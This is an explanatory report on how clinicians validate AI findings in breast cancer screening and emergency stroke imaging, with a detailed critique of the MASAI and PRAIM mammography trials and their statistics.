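# Human validation of AI findings in breast cancer screening and stroke imaging

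## How mammograms and stroke scans are read, and where software enters

In medical imaging, human validation means that a qualified clinician checks a software finding in an individual patient before anyone acts on it. It matters most where hospitals already use such software every day, notably in breast cancer screening and emergency stroke care. In breast cancer screening, software scores the X-rays of healthy women for signs of cancer. In stroke care, it searches brain scans for bleeding and blocked arteries, and alerts the doctors on duty. A clinician usually looks at the scan as well.

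That second look takes time that radiology departments are short of. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the United Kingdom's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028. Whether the second look is worth the time depends on how often the software is wrong and how often a clinician would notice. Evaluation, the testing of a product before hospitals use it, answers only part of this, because a product with excellent average results can still be wrong about a particular woman's mammogram.

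### From invitation to diagnosis in breast screening

England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women for breast screening every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday. Suppose a 56-year-old woman with no symptoms accepts. A mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast, called mammograms, in an appointment of about half an hour, according to *Breast screening pathway requirements* (updated in 2025), which describes each stage of the programme. The woman then goes home without a result.

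Over the next few days, two readers, who are radiologists or other trained specialists such as consultant radiographers, interpret her images. This double reading is usual in European screening programmes and mandatory in the English one. *Breast screening*, the English guidance on image reading (updated in 2024), requires each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year. Services can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, and the guidance cites evidence that this "blind" reading finds more cancers but also produces more false alarms. In practice, the paperwork sometimes reveals the first opinion to the second reader.

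Each reader either clears the woman until her next routine screen or proposes a recall, which means inviting her back for more tests. If the two disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall her. Some services also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, to limit a high recall rate. Arbitration can only remove recalls that a reader has proposed, so it cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

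In the part of Warren and colleagues' study that involved only human readers, at least one of two readers would have recalled 8.7% of women without cancer. Arbitration reduced this to 3.5%. The arbitrating readers, who reviewed old images for the study, also dismissed about 7% of the cancers that the original screening had found.

Most women receive a normal result within two weeks. The service offers women who need further checks an appointment at an assessment clinic within three weeks of their screen. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* recommends telling them by letter, timed so that it does not arrive on a Friday or at the weekend, when they could not reach anyone to ask about it. In 2023–24, screening services referred 68,664 women for further checks and found cancer in 16,677, or about one in four (NHS England, 2025).

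At the clinic she has what the programme calls triple assessment: more imaging, a clinical examination and, if something suspicious remains, a needle biopsy. The imaging usually includes ultrasound and may include magnified X-ray views. A senior clinician, the "responsible assessor", must be satisfied that the tests were adequate and signs off the case. If no biopsy was taken, a second assessor should review the decision before she returns to routine screening. After a biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue and the different specialists meet to agree on the result. If she has cancer, a clinician and a specialist nurse tell her in person. Occasionally the tests are inconclusive, and under *Breast screening care pathway* (2025) she then returns to the clinic after a year.

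A reader or a program can use a screening mammogram only to decide whether a woman needs more tests, because diagnosing cancer requires a tissue sample. If either wrongly flags a healthy woman, several people and several tests check the finding before any treatment, so the harm is mostly anxiety and perhaps a needle biopsy. When both readers wrongly clear a woman, nobody looks again until her next screen three years later, unless she notices a symptom first. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due an interval cancer.

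### From arrival to treatment in stroke

A stroke is a sudden brain injury caused by either a blocked artery (ischaemic stroke) or bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage, or ICH). About 91% of strokes in high-income countries are ischaemic, according to *Diagnosis of Ischemic Stroke* (Malikova and Weichet, 2022).

Suppose a man of 70 drops his cup at breakfast and cannot finish a sentence. At the emergency department, the stroke team first tries to establish when the symptoms began or, if nobody saw them begin, when he was last well, because the treatments have time limits. A doctor takes a brief history, examines him, and scores his weakness, speech trouble and other deficits on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale. He then has a CT scan, which uses X-rays to build cross-sections of the head. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, allows at most an hour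 from arrival to scan. The NKyTribune's *New guideline expands stroke treatment for adults, offers first pediatric stroke guidance* gives the American target as 25 minutes.

The first scan is a plain CT, without injected dye, and its most urgent purpose is to rule out a bleed. Fresh blood generally shows up bright. Damage from a blocked artery may not show at all in the first hours, so a normal CT does not rule out a stroke, according to BMJ Best Practice. Once the scan has ruled out a bleed, the doctor diagnoses an ischaemic stroke largely from the patient's symptoms and examination.

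The safeguard matters because a clot and a bleed can cause the same symptoms but need opposite treatments. In an ischaemic stroke, a clot starves part of the brain of blood, and doctors try to restore the flow. Thrombolysis does this with a drug, alteplase or tenecteplase, that can dissolve clots anywhere in the body. In a haemorrhage, clotting at the torn vessel limits the bleeding, so the same injection could turn a survivable bleed into a fatal one. If a patient with a haemorrhage takes a blood thinner, doctors reverse its effect, which would be the wrong thing to do for someone with a blocked artery.

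If the plain CT shows no bleed and the man is within 4.5 hours of onset with a disabling deficit, he can have thrombolysis at once. The current American guideline, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), also supports thrombolysis for selected patients up to nine hours after onset when more advanced imaging shows brain tissue that can still be saved.

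A second scan, CT angiography, shows whether the patient needs more than a drug. A radiographer injects dye into a vein so that the arteries stand out on the scan. The team is looking for a large vessel occlusion (LVO), a clot blocking one of the brain's main arteries. Such a clot may call for thrombectomy, in which a specialist removes it through a catheter. In the guideline, Prabhakaran and colleagues estimate that at most 10–15% of patients with acute stroke are eligible, but for those who are, the benefit is among the largest in medicine. Doctors may need to treat as few as three patients for one more to have a better outcome. The benefit shrinks the longer treatment is delayed. The flowchart from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England, allows thrombectomy up to 24 hours after onset, but after the first six hours it requires proof that some brain tissue can still be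 saved.

Thrombectomy requires a CT angiogram as well as a plain CT, while thrombolysis does not require the angiogram, and hospitals lose time between the two scans. Software that looks for a blocked artery on the angiogram cannot start until that scan is done. *CT-to-CT angiography time* (Sarnecki, Mancuso-Marcello and colleagues, 2026) covers patients whom 18 hospitals in south-east England referred to a London centre for thrombectomy. At the London centre, 98% of patients had the angiogram within ten minutes of the plain CT, but at the referring hospitals about a third waited half an hour or more. The paper also gives a mean gap of 62 minutes for the referring hospitals, which is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which over half the patients had both scans within ten minutes. The angiogram adds about three minutes on the machine.

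A stroke scan is much closer to treatment than a mammogram is. No biopsy follows it, and a misreading can lead to a harmful injection within minutes. But the stroke doctor, unlike the mammogram reader, can check the scan against the symptoms of an ill patient in the room. If the software reports no blocked artery in a man who cannot speak or move his right arm, the doctor has good reason to look again.

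### How a network turns an image into a flag

A computer stores a mammogram or a slice of a CT scan as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. The software that now analyses these images is usually a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that use millions of adjustable values called weights. The early steps combine neighbouring points to detect small patterns such as edges. Later steps combine these patterns into larger shapes, and the last step produces a score, for example between 0 and 1.

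Developers train the network on examples instead of writing rules for what a cancer looks like. They collect many old scans with known outcomes and label each scan with its outcome. They run a scan through the network, compare its score with the label, and use an algorithm to shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many repetitions, scans with disease tend to get higher scores than scans without it. The developers then test the network on scans they kept out of training.

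What a network learns depends heavily on the labels in its training data. For mammograms, a "cancer" label can come from a biopsy, but "no cancer" takes years of follow-up to establish. For head scans, the label is often what one or more radiologists concluded, and a network trained on their conclusions will tend to miss what they miss. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of disease only if someone has checked that about 80 in 100 scans with that score turn out to show disease.

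The software marks a scan as suspicious if its score is above a chosen threshold, and as clear if it is below. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, and raising it does the reverse, so the same product can perform very differently at two different thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this tradeoff for all possible thresholds. The network cannot determine which threshold to use, because that depends on a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found.

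Published sensitivities also depend on which cancers are counted. Warren and colleagues report a sensitivity of only 48.0% for ordinary double reading with arbitration. They followed the women for 39 months and counted as missed every cancer that appeared in that time, including those found at the next screen, some of which no reader could have seen earlier. For cancers that the original screening had caught, the figure was 92.6%. A comparison between software and readers is fair only if both are tested on the same cancers, and a set made up solely of cancers that readers found will overstate the readers' sensitivity.

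### The roles software can take

The same score can do quite different jobs, and the place of the clinician's check changes with the job.

Triage software sorts scans by urgency or risk and leaves the interpretation to a reader. In an emergency department, it might move a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's list or send an alert to the stroke team's phones, but the radiologist still reads every scan. In screening, a risk score can also determine how many readers look at a mammogram, as in the Swedish trial MASAI.

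Other products mark suspicious areas while the reader is examining the image, often with a box and a score. NICE's guidance on stroke products covers this kind of supporting software, meant "to help clinical decision making". The reader has to check each mark, but their judgement is no longer independent after seeing the software's marks. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.

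Software can also replace the second reader of a mammogram. One person reads the images, the software also flags or clears them, and human arbitrators settle any disagreement. If the first reader and the software both clear the images, no second person looks at them.

A more cautious use is to recheck scans that human readers have already cleared. The software scores them and sends the most suspicious back for another look. It can add recalls but never cancel one, so its mistakes lead to extra reading time and some needless recalls, and any cancer it misses is one the readers had already missed.

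Finally, software can read some scans alone, in most proposals those with the lowest scores. Its output is final and no clinician opens the image, which removes both human validation and the labour of reading for those scans. American medical device law puts several of these software roles in separate categories.

### What a flag is worth

A clinician who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. That figure is the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, and also on prevalence, the share of the scanned people who have the disease to begin with:

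positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no particular product.

| | Screening mammograms | Emergency head scans |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| With the disease | 80 have cancer | 100 have a bleed |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 93% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
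| True flags | 64 | 93 |
| False flags | 992 | 45 |
| Positive predictive value | about 6% | about 67% |
| Disease among cleared scans | 16 in 8,944 | 7 in 862 |

The two imaginary products are fairly similar in quality. Their positive predictive values are 6% and 67% mainly because one person in 125 has the disease in the first column and one in ten has it in the second. With so many healthy women, even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than there are cancers. Improving the sensitivity hardly helps, because a mammogram product that caught all 80 cancers at the same specificity would still have a positive predictive value of only about 7%. Raising the specificity to 96.5%, the level that Warren and colleagues measured for two human readers with arbitration, would cut the false flags from 992 to about 347 and raise the positive predictive value to about 16%.

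The assumed number of cancers is close to the actual rate. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) gives a rate of 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened in 2024–25, or 90 in 10,000. About one in four women recalled by the English programme has cancer, much more than 6%, because a recall there follows two readings and often arbitration.

The two columns describe different jobs for the person who checks flags. On the mammograms, the reader dismisses between 15 and 16 false flags for every cancer. Without that check, 10.6% of all the women would be recalled, against 4.2% in the human arm of the London study, so at this threshold the check spares hundreds of women a needless clinic visit. The risk is that a reader who has rightly dismissed fifteen flags in a row will dismiss the sixteenth out of habit, even though it marks a cancer. On the head scans, two flags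 in three are right, so the easier mistake is to accept a false one. A doctor who trusts a false report of bleeding will withhold thrombolysis from a patient who needs it.

Most of the work would be in checking the cleared scans. Readers would have to go through 8,944 mammograms to look for the 16 missed cancers, about 559 for each cancer, and they would not find all 16 because some would be invisible to anyone. The 7 missed bleeds are among 862 head scans, about one in 123. That search is smaller but far more urgent, because a patient with a missed bleed could next be given a clot-dissolving drug.

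In the mammogram example, 99.8% of the women the software clears are free of cancer, but this figure is high mainly because 99.2% of all the women screened are free of it. Being cleared lowers a woman's estimated chance of having cancer from 8 in 1,000 to a little under 2 in 1,000. If the software's scores carry useful information, the remaining cancers should be more common just below the threshold than at the bottom of the scale. A service with few readers could then focus their time on the women just below the threshold instead of spreading it evenly over all 8,944 who were cleared.

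## MASAI: software that decides how many radiologists read a mammogram

In the large MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) at a Swedish breast unit, software scored each mammogram for its risk of cancer, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The three main papers, published in 2023, 2025 and 2026, cover in turn whether the arrangement was safe enough to continue, what kinds of cancer it found, and how many interval cancers followed.

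### How the trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden. The Swedish programme invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 months to two years, and some women at higher risk every year. The ethics authority had waived written consent, but the invitation letter described the trial, and 172 women opted out. After each woman's X-rays, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned her to either reading with software or ordinary double reading. The analysis covers all but 19 of the 105,934 women assigned, with 53,043 in the software group and 52,872 in the control group.

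Neither the women nor the radiographers who took the images knew who was in which group, but the radiologists did. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so the same 16 radiologists read for both groups.

The software was Transpara, version 1.7.0, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in their 2023 paper, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, that the labelled cancers included some that radiologists had missed on an earlier mammogram even though they were visible.

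Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, call scores of 8 and 9 "intermediate risk", but these mammograms also had a single reader. Summaries of the trial often describe this rule imprecisely. For example, the American cardiologist Eric Topol, in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*, describes a comparison of two radiologists with one radiologist supported by AI, which leaves out the women whose mammograms scored 10.

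For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists were supposed to read the images without the marks first, then turn the marks on. The score was visible from the start, both in the list of cases and on the image screen, so radiologists in the software group always knew how the software had rated a mammogram when they read it.

Only radiologists could decide to recall a woman. They had instructions to do so when a mammogram's score was in the highest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. When two radiologists read a case, the second could see the first one's opinion, as is usual in that region. In either group, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two colleagues decided together. If the software failed to produce a score, which happened in fewer than 1% of cases, the mammogram had ordinary double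 reading.

Lång and colleagues break down the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the software group, 306 of whom had no score:

| Score | Women | Radiologists | Marks shown | Women recalled | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | no | 259 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | yes | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | yes | 416 | 208 | 14 |

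### What the trial found

The 2023 paper reported a safety check done after about 80,000 women had joined. The investigators worried that radiologists would miss more cancers with fewer readings, and they could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women, against a usual rate of about 5. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), but the rate with the software was well above the stopping threshold.

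Most of the results for all the women come from Hernström and colleagues. Their interval cancer, sensitivity and specificity results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the true values compatible with the data. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

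| | Double reading | With software | Ratio (software ÷ double reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 262 | 338 | |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 765 | 772 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 25.5% (22.9–28.3) | 30.5% (27.8–33.3) | 1.19 (1.04–1.37) |
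| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 | |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

In the software group, radiologists found 76 more cancers while recalling only 83 more women. They also did 44.2% fewer readings, including those at consensus meetings. Nobody measured the time saved, but at 50 mammograms an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours of a radiologist's work.

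Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. It was 338 of 420 in the software group and 262 of 355 in the control group. The London figure of 48.0% for double reading is not comparable with these, because Warren and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screen as missed.

### Why "12% fewer interval cancers" is not an established result

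MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with interval cancers as its main outcome. Such a trial tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one, which is reasonable when the new method has another advantage, in this case saving radiologists' time. The investigators must state in advance how much worse a result they would tolerate. The MASAI team chose a limit of 20% more interval cancers, so the software group would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of its interval cancer rate to the control group's lay below 1.20.

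The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software group passed narrowly. The trial did not show that the software reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval included 1.00. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The "12%" comes from the middle estimate, a ratio of 0.88, based on 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it, a difference of 11 in more than 100,000 women. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.41).

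Many reports nevertheless presented the 12% reduction as a finding. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries The Lancet's announcement, states that the software "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, put the figure in the headline of *MASAI RCT* (2026). An outside breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called it a clinically relevant improvement. The headline of Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reversed the result, although the article's first sentence reports the 12% reduction.

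The investigators were more careful in the paper. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, quotes their statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority", meaning it was too small to detect a modest reduction reliably. The same caution applies to the claim that the software group had fewer aggressive interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues present those counts only as description. By a simple calculation, the largest relative difference, 43 against 59 cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, has a confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 1.08, so it too could be due to chance.

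The size of the margin is also open to argument. In a group of this size, a 20% increase in interval cancers would mean about 19 more women whose cancer surfaced after a clear screen. Lång and colleagues say they chose the margin by weighing interval cancers against the reading workload. That is a judgement about what a health service should accept, and someone who would tolerate an increase of only 10% would have to conclude that MASAI had not ruled out a larger one. The result also depended on the AI group having fewer interval cancers. If each group had had 88, the upper limit would have been about 1.34 and the trial would not have met its margin.

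### Separating the marks from the reading rule

Most mammograms in the software group had one reader, instead of two as in the control group. The software group's radiologists also saw a score, saw marks on the riskier images, and were instructed to recall most women at the very top of the scale. No group had only one of these changes, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

The reading rule on its own should have led to a few missed cancers, because a second reader usually finds some that the first missed. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Since radiologists found 1.4 more per 1,000 in the software group despite fewer readings, the gain very probably came from what the software showed them.

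The score may have helped as much as the marks. People searching for something rare tend to overlook it. A radiologist reading ordinary screening mammograms encounters a cancer in about 1 in 200 cases, but among those with a score of 10 it was 1 in 14. The investigators wanted the score to make readers more suspicious of high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. They were deliberately using the kind of influence that people worry about as automation bias. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists had both the score and the marks, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

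Hernström and colleagues compare their result with three earlier studies that used the software differently. In a Spanish study of 11,998 women, two radiologists read every image with software support, and cancer detection on ordinary mammograms was 8.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years. In studies from Sweden and Hungary, adding software to the reading process increased detection by only 4–5%. In the Swedish study, radiologists saw the software's information only at the consensus meeting. These results fit the view that radiologists gain most from seeing the software's findings while they read, but the studies used different products, and the Spanish study's comparison with earlier years is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

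Computer-aided detection, an older generation of marking software, raised false alarms and costs in screening without convincingly increasing the detection of invasive cancers. Partly for this reason, MASAI's investigators limited the marks to scores of 8 and above.

The investigators never ran the software on the control group's mammograms, so nobody can compare the two groups score by score. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's images for later reanalysis. Scoring the control images could narrow the question. It would show, for instance, how many cancers two unaided radiologists found among women whom the software would have rated 8 or 9.

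### How far the result carries

All the readings took place at one unit in Malmö, on images from one make of mammography machine, with one version of one product, as the papers acknowledge. Lång and colleagues reply that differences between products will probably matter less than differences between radiologists, but the trial could not test this with only one product. The Swedish setting is also unusual. The control group's recall rate was 1.9%, compared with 4.2% for the human readers in the London study, and English women wait longer between screens, so a missed cancer has more time to grow. EDITH, a British trial, should provide evidence from that setting. The MASAI investigators did not record ethnicity, although up to 35% of the women eligible for screening in the area had an immigrant background.

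Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Less experienced readers tend to raise more false alarms and may be less willing to dismiss a mark they disagree with. The investigators accept that a service adopting their method would probably have to reconsider who is qualified to read alone.

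Because the radiologists knew which group they were reading for, they might also have taken more care with the software group. Two of them, including Kristina Lång, who led the trial, also co-wrote the papers. However, random assignment spread the same radiologists over both groups, and only Lång among them learned the early results before all the women had joined.

The radiologists' behaviour may have changed during the trial. The increase in detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software and perhaps coming to trust it more. More trust could help at first and later do harm, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely on the software too much if they come to regard it as proven. Lång and colleagues also take the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the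 software did not mislead the radiologists, but that rate measures only needless recalls. A radiologist who trusted a low score too much would miss cancers, which would appear later as interval cancers. The interval cancer result is reassuring on this point for the group as a whole, within its wide margin.

### Whether the extra cancers mattered

Screening sometimes finds a cancer that would never have troubled the woman, because it grows very slowly or because she would have died of something else first. This is called overdiagnosis. She may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without any benefit, and doctors cannot tell afterwards that her cancer was overdiagnosed. A method that finds 29% more cancers could increase overdiagnosis.

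To address the concern about overdiagnosis, the investigators looked at the types of additional cancer found in the software group. Low-grade in situ cancers, abnormal cells that have not broken out of the milk duct and may never do so, are the most likely to be overdiagnosed, and each group had three. Of the 21 additional ductal in situ cancers in the software group, 12 were high-grade and 9 were intermediate. Overdiagnosis is a poor explanation for the software group's 53 additional invasive cancers. That group had 16 "triple-negative" cancers, an aggressive invasive type, compared with 6 in the control group.

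This answer is good for in situ cancers but incomplete for invasive ones. The largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, with 100 cancers against 67 (ratio 1.49, interval 1.09 to 2.03). Some of these women may well have benefited from early treatment, but grade I is also the invasive group where one would expect overdiagnosis.

The totals point to the same uncertainty. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to find, but by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 screening and interval cancers in the software group and 355 in the control group. If the software had only brought forward cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed between screens, the totals would have been about equal. The difference of 65 must therefore be due to cancers that the control group's next screen would find, cancers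 that would otherwise never have been diagnosed, and chance. The extra cancers also raise the software group's measured sensitivity, because each cancer found at screening counts as a success whether or not it would ever have caused harm. Without those 65, the group's sensitivity would be about 77%, much closer to the control group's 74%.

The next screening rounds should help to settle this. If the software found cancers early, the control group should catch up as its own cancers become visible. If it does not catch up, overdiagnosis is the likelier explanation. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, already interprets the small invasive cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be right, but one round of screening is not enough to show it.

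The trial also does not show that fewer women will die of breast cancer. Follow-up lasted two years, and deaths from a cancer found at screening usually come much later, if at all. Finding more small tumours is a reason to expect a benefit, but does not prove one. Lång and colleagues give the example of tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds up a layered image of the breast. It finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but studies have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers. It is also unclear whether the software saves money, because the saving from fewer readings must be weighed against the price of the software and of treating the additional cancers.

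### One radiologist with software, two without, and none

MASAI supports a policy in which one radiologist with software reads the mammograms of most women, and two radiologists with software read those of the few with the highest scores. Compared with two unaided radiologists for everyone, this policy found more cancers and produced no more false alarms, and its interval cancer rate stayed within the agreed margin. The trial is weaker evidence that one radiologist with software is as good as two without. In its first part, 208 of the cancers found in the software group (85%) were in women with a score of 10, whose images two radiologists had read. The trial cannot show how many of those cancers a single radiologist would have caught.

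The single reader may also have missed some invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. This was the only major type that radiologists found less often in the software group, with 31 cases against 40. The difference could easily be due to chance (the interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23), and a retrospective study cited by Hernström and colleagues gives no sign that the software scores these cancers too low. The difference is still a reason to look at this type separately in later trials.

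The trial did not test software working without a radiologist, since no woman's result came from the software alone, so it does not show whether replacing radiologists would succeed or fail. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the 2026 paper, says in the announcement carried by ecancer that the study does not support replacing them.

The trial does show how much the radiologists filtered the software's findings. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the software's highest risk group, despite instructions to recall all but the obvious false alarms. In the first part of the trial, this group had 490 women, of whom the radiologists recalled 189 and found cancer in 136. If the software had recalled all 490 by itself, at least 28% would have had cancer, compared with 25% of the women recalled in the control group at that stage. The case for automatic recall is therefore stronger for this small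 group than one might expect. But the group contained only 56% of the cancers found. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have meant 2,875 recalls, with cancer found in about one woman in 14.

Radiologists read 30,464 mammograms with low scores, from 1 to 7, and found six cancers. They also recalled 253 women who turned out not to have cancer. Some of those recalls were for a lump or other symptom the woman had reported, which the image-based score does not take into account. A service that skipped reading these mammograms would have avoided three-quarters of the first readings but missed at least those six cancers, unless the women's symptoms had brought them to a doctor anyway.

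## PRAIM, GEMINI and EDITH: software as a check on the human reader

MASAI's radiologists knew the software's score before they looked at a mammogram. In two other studies, PRAIM in Germany and GEMINI in Scotland, software prompted someone to look again after a reader had cleared the images. The British trial EDITH will test one arrangement with the software after the reader and another with it before.

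### How PRAIM's alert worked

The German programme screens women aged 50 to 69 with double reading. If either radiologist finds a mammogram suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023 at 12 sites that added Vara MG, a program from the German company Vara. The 119 radiologists could choose whether to use it.

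Vara MG labels the least suspicious mammograms, nearly 60% of the total, as "normal", and radiologists see this label in their list of cases before they open the images. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist marks one of these as unsuspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. The remaining mammograms, about 40%, get neither a label nor an alert.

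The delay is meant to limit automation bias, because radiologists commit to an opinion before they see any mark. That opinion is still not fully independent of the software, because a radiologist who sees no "normal" label knows that the woman belongs to the riskier 40%, where nearly all the cancers were.

A woman was in the software group if at least one of her two radiologists submitted the report through Vara's viewer. That group had 260,739 women, and the control group had 201,079. For 152,970 women in the software group, only one radiologist used the viewer, and the other could not see the software's results.

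In the software group, 3,959 mammograms scored high enough for the safety net. The radiologist using the viewer had already found 1,726 of these suspicious, so they needed no alert. Radiologists saw an alert for the other 2,233, accepting 1,077 and rejecting 1,156. About half of the accepted alerts led to a recall. Of the 541 women recalled, 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the software group.

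Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because the alert appeared when one radiologist had cleared the images, and the other radiologist's suspicion alone would still have sent the case to the consensus conference. Nobody knows yet how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts, but the investigators plan to look for them after two to three years of follow-up.

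Radiologists also checked the "normal" labels. They sent 8,032 of the 154,891 labelled mammograms to a consensus conference, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither label nor alert and 99 seconds for those in the safety net.

Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias from the "normal" label may help by discouraging needless recalls. The raw counts show no sign of this. Among women whose images the software scored as normal, radiologists recalled 12.3 per 1,000 in the software group and 10.8 per 1,000 in the control group. They also found fewer cancers among these women in the software group, 20 in 154,891 compared with 25 in 107,164 in the control group. The label may have made some radiologists less watchful, but the numbers are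 small and the two groups differed from the start.

### How far to trust PRAIM's comparison

The published result is that radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled 2.5% fewer women (from 6.5% fewer to 1.7% more). These figures come from a statistical adjustment, and the unadjusted ones look quite different:

| | Software, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | Software, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
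|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists saw the "normal" label before they chose which viewer to use. Some read all the "normal" mammograms in Vara's viewer, which could present them one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because marks made in one viewer did not display properly in another at the consensus conference. The control group therefore got more than its share of suspicious mammograms, which made the software look worse at finding cancer and better at avoiding recalls.

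The investigators learned of the habit during data collection and changed their analysis plan. For each mammogram, they estimated the probability of being in the software group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a "normal" label. They gave the most weight to mammograms with a probability close to a half, which came mainly from radiologists who used both viewers.

Several checks support the result on detection. Adjusting for age, breast density and other factors left the increase at 17.6%, and adjusting for individual radiologists instead of pairs gave 19.0%. In a placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, the difference was 0.8%. Its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis could not exclude a moderate bias.

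The result on recalls depends much more on the adjustment, which turns a 16% increase into a slight decrease. This reversal must come mainly from adjusting for which radiologists read the images. The "normal" label cannot explain it, because the software group had more recalls both among women with the label and among those without it (92 against 70 per 1,000). It is plausible that the radiologists who used Vara's viewer most also recalled the most women, but the claim that recalls did not rise is weaker than it would be in a randomised trial because it depends on this adjustment.

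The adjustment also treats all mammograms without a label alike. If radiologists tended to move the most obviously suspicious of these to their usual viewer, the control group would still have had an excess of cancers, and the study would understate what the software adds. The adjusted rate of grade III invasive cancers, the most aggressive grade, was 28.7% lower in the software group (interval 1.4% to 48.4% lower). This hints at a remaining imbalance, because an alert that can only add suspicions should not lower the rate. The difference could also be due to chance, since the paper compares many subgroups, or the "normal" label could have led radiologists to overlook a few of these cancers.

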